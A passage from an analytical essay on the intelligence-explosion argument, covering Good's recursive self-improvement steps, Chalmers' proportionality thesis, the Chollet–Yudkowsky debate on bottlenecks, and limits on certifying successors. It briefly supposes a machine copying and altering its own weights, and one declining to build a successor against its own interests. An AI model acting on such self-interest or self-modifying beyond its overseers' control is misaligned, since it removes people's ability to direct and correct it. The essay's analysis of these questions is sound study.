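3. M1 is itself a machine that people can design, so M1 can design something better than M1. Call the result M2.
4. M2 is better at designing machines than M1, so by the same reasoning it can design something better than M2.
5. The same holds for every later machine, until one of them is far more intelligent than people.

None of these steps includes understanding as a condition. M1 has to produce a better machine, but it may use any method, including the one that produced M1.

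Whether that method will work again depends on what it was. Chalmers distinguishes methods that are easy to extend from methods that aren't. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but getting better at reproducing doesn't produce geniuses. Brain emulation is also limited, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original, though it might run faster. Machine learning is more promising, since engineers can improve the learning procedure or continue the training and check whether the score rises. A machine with an engineer's skills could do the same without a theory of intelligence. It could also copy its own weights, change the copy, test it, and delete it if it was worse, which nobody can do with a human brain.

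### How large each gain has to be

Good's steps imply that each machine is better than the last, but not by how much. An endless series of improvements can add up to very little. Suppose the first redesign raises a machine's score on some scale by 10 points, and each later gain is r times the one before. After n rounds, the total gain is

10 × (r^n − 1) ÷ (r − 1),

or simply 10 × n if r is exactly 1.

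| Each gain compared with the last (r) | Total after 5 rounds | Total after 20 rounds | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19.4 | 20.0 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 41 | 88 | 100 |
| 1 | 50 | 200 | none |
| 1.1 | 61 | 573 | none |

Suppose the first round of self-improvement adds 10 points. If each later gain is half the one before, the total never passes 20, however many rounds follow. If each is 1.1 times the one before, the total reaches about 573 after twenty rounds. The early rounds would be a poor guide to whether gains were shrinking or growing. After five rounds, gains that shrink by a tenth each time add up to 41 points and gains that grow by a tenth add up to 61, and rough tests could easily miss that difference.

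The proportionality thesis, as Chalmers calls it, holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considers it the most crucial assumption in the argument and describes how it could fail. A 10% increase in intelligence might lead to a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, so that the machines would level off about 21% above where they started.

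He still finds the thesis plausible because small differences in ability between people seem to lead to large differences in what they design. His example is that Turing designed a computer, while an average person designs nothing important. This is weak evidence, since Turing was also lucky to be working when electronics was about to make computers practical.

Faster hardware would not raise a ceiling on intelligence. If the first round takes two years and each machine works twice as fast as its predecessor, the next rounds take 1 year, 0.5 years and so on. All the rounds would be over within four years, if physics allowed it, but with r at 0.5 the machines would still gain only 20 points. However, Chalmers points out that a machine slightly cleverer than people and far faster could have some of the effects of an explosion.

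### An explosion without a definition

The table assumes a scale of intelligence, and the choice of scale matters. Scores of 10, 100 and 1,000 show growing gains, but their logarithms, 1, 2 and 3, show equal ones. Chalmers accepts that rescaling can make the argument fail, so he restricts the argument to scales that fit people's intuitions about intelligence. That restriction will not satisfy sceptics who think nobody can define intelligence.

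He offers them a version of the argument that leaves out intelligence, so nobody has to define it. This version needs some ability, G, such as programming, that meets two conditions. People must be able to build a machine with more G than they have, and more G must bring at least proportionately more ability to build machines with G. If each generation has 1.1 times the G of the last, G grows a hundredfold in 49 generations.

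People would care about the result only if other abilities, such as doing science, rose along with G. They could rise more slowly than G. If a hundredfold rise in scientific ability needs a thousandfold rise in programming ability, it takes 73 generations instead of 49. But the abilities might not be linked at all, and then a machine could become superb at rewriting its own code without getting any better at physics. Chalmers answers that such a machine might still write another program that was good at physics. He regards the strength of these links as an open question.

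### Chollet and the bottlenecks

In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, François Chollet argued that intelligence belongs to a system made up of a brain, a body, an environment and a culture. Nobody can raise it indefinitely by improving the brain alone, just as a factory can't produce more by speeding up one conveyor belt. He pointed out that people with extremely high IQs don't usually solve great problems. In a later interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that Einstein might have remained a patent clerk if he had not met the right problem at the right time.

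He also argued that no individual could build an AI more intelligent than themselves. Civilisation as a whole may manage it, with its books, computers and billions of brains, and a machine would be one more contributor to that effort.

Yudkowsky wrote a point-by-point response, *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), for MIRI, the research institute he founded. He asked why Chollet's argument wouldn't also prove that people can't be much more capable than chimpanzees, which have bodies, environments and companions too. Chollet could answer that people owe most of their advantage to culture. But chimpanzees given the same surroundings don't learn physics, so brains must have been a bottleneck at some point. The modest achievements of people with high IQs are also only weak evidence for Chollet's argument, since all human brains have nearly the same design and the differences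 between them may be tiny compared with what is possible.

Yudkowsky's main example was AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that taught itself Go in three days and surpassed everything people had learned about the game. So a single system can sometimes get further than a civilisation. But Go suits Yudkowsky's case unusually well, because the program's whole environment was a set of rules that a computer can run millions of times, whereas a new chip has to be manufactured. AI research falls in between, since its experiments run on computers but the large ones are slow and expensive.

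Waiting for experiments can limit progress severely. If a share w of a project's time goes on waiting and the rest is thinking, then making the thinking s times faster speeds up the whole project by a factor of

1 ÷ (w + (1 − w) ÷ s).

Yudkowsky guessed that researchers who thought a thousand times faster might make progress 50 times faster. By this formula, he was assuming that they originally spent only about 2% of their working time waiting. If the share were 20%, progress would be just five times faster. Chollet's objection is a good reason to doubt the most extreme forecasts. But even a fivefold increase would be enormous, and machines might find ways to get by with fewer experiments.

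Chollet's best evidence is the history of science, which already improves itself, since discoveries lead to better instruments and computers. In the interview he said that science consumes exponentially growing resources but makes only steady progress. He cited a study in which Michael Nielsen asked experts to rate the importance of discoveries from the past century or more. It found no acceleration in any field. In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky broadly accepted this for recent history. He blamed the lack of acceleration on bureaucracy and on every new scientist having to learn everything from the beginning, whereas a program can be copied.

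In a simple model, each discovery takes twice as much work as the last. If the number of researchers also doubles each time, discoveries come at a steady rate, as Chollet describes. Human discoveries don't directly produce new researchers, but if the researchers are programs, a discovery can make them cheaper to run or better at their work. If each discovery triples the amount of research the programs can do, the next one takes two thirds as long. If it increases that amount by half, the next one takes a third longer. So even if science has progressed steadily for a century, it could speed up or slow down once programs do the research.

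Yudkowsky also cited world economic output, which has grown exponentially even though it depends on many inputs that might have run short. This growth refutes Chollet's claim that self-improving systems cannot grow exponentially in practice. But it is not evidence of an explosion, because an economy that grows by 3% a year takes 23 years to double.

In the interview, Chollet accepted that recursive self-improvement is "absolutely a real thing" and denied only that it usually leads to an explosion. He also thought ability might grow exponentially, to some extent, within a specific field. That is a large concession if the field is designing machines, though he could reply that designing machines draws on all other fields.

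### A successor that nobody can certify

A machine might also be unable to tell whether its successor was intelligent. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that no computer program, including one that the machine runs on itself, can certify general intelligence in every case.

He defines AGI relative to a set of tasks, how often each one comes up, a way of scoring them, and a budget of time and other resources. To count as AGI, a machine has to meet nine conditions, including breadth, which might require success on 95% of tasks drawn at random. A certifier would be a program that reads any machine's code and always correctly determines whether the machine meets the conditions.

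Majumdar relies on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that extends the halting problem to nearly every question about what programs do. Applied to AGI, the reasoning is as follows:

1. Take any program P, and a machine A that meets the definition of AGI.
2. Write a machine B that first runs P to the end and then behaves exactly like A.
3. If P stops, B is an AGI. If P runs forever, B never starts on its tasks, so it isn't one.
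4. The certifier's answer about B would therefore settle whether P stops, and no program can settle that for every P.

Majumdar calls this a Gödel–Tarski limit, after Gödel's theorem and Alfred Tarski's related result about truth in formal languages. He concludes that plans for self-improvement are "ill-posed" if they depend on a machine certifying itself or its successors.

The proof does not fit well with his own definition, which gives every machine a limited budget. If B has one hour per task and P takes a year to stop, B fails even though P stops. A tester could run B for the full hour and see what it did. If the list of tasks is finite, trying them all would settle the question in principle, though perhaps not in practice. The argument is stronger for machines with no time limit.

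Even without this difficulty, the theorem would only rule out a certifier that works for *every* machine. Programmers can prove that many particular programs stop, despite the halting problem. A machine could likewise restrict itself to changes it can check. Chalmers mentions the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's "Gödel machine", a theoretical design that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Nobody had built one when Chalmers wrote, and he saw large practical obstacles.

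A machine can also improve without proving anything. Suppose the old version solves 600 of 1,000 new problems and the altered copy solves 680 of another 1,000 of the same kind. Luck alone would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand comparisons, so the copy is very probably better at such problems. If the machine tries thousands of copies, some will score higher by luck, but it can test those again on fresh problems. Majumdar allows that a machine may improve on the tasks it observes. It can't be certain of improving on tasks it hasn't seen, but human engineering and natural selection have also worked without that certainty.

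Testing is much worse at finding rare faults than common ones. If a machine does something disastrous on one task in 10,000, a run of 1,000 tests will miss the fault about 90% of the time. Over many generations, such faults could accumulate unnoticed. This is a serious safety problem, and it might even stop self-improvement. Chalmers thought that a lack of motivation, or a deliberate effort to prevent an intelligence explosion, was a likelier obstacle than any limit on ability. He suggests that a machine more intelligent than people might decline to build a successor because it was against its interests. A machine that couldn't check what its successor would do would have an obvious reason to decline.

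### AI systems that do AI research

Companies now use AI systems to develop new ones, so Good's argument can be judged partly on evidence. But the share of the research that machines do is a poor guide to whether an intelligence explosion has begun.

Suppose a company finds that machines now lead a quarter of its AI research, up from almost none six months earlier. That figure would depend on what counted as leading and who rated it. The machines might also have taken over mostly work that is easy to check, such as engineering, while people still judged which findings were worthwhile.

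Such a rise would not mean that the research was going much faster, either. If the machines did their quarter of the work instantly, the other three quarters would still take as long as before, so the whole would go only 1 ÷ 0.75 = 1.33 times as fast. To double the pace this way, machines would have to do half the work instantly. This calculation leaves out any help they might give people with the rest.

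However, machines could do a growing share of the work without producing growing returns. Their share could reach 100% while each new model improved on the last by less than the one before. To find out which row of the table applies, researchers would have to measure, over several generations, how much each model contributes to the next.
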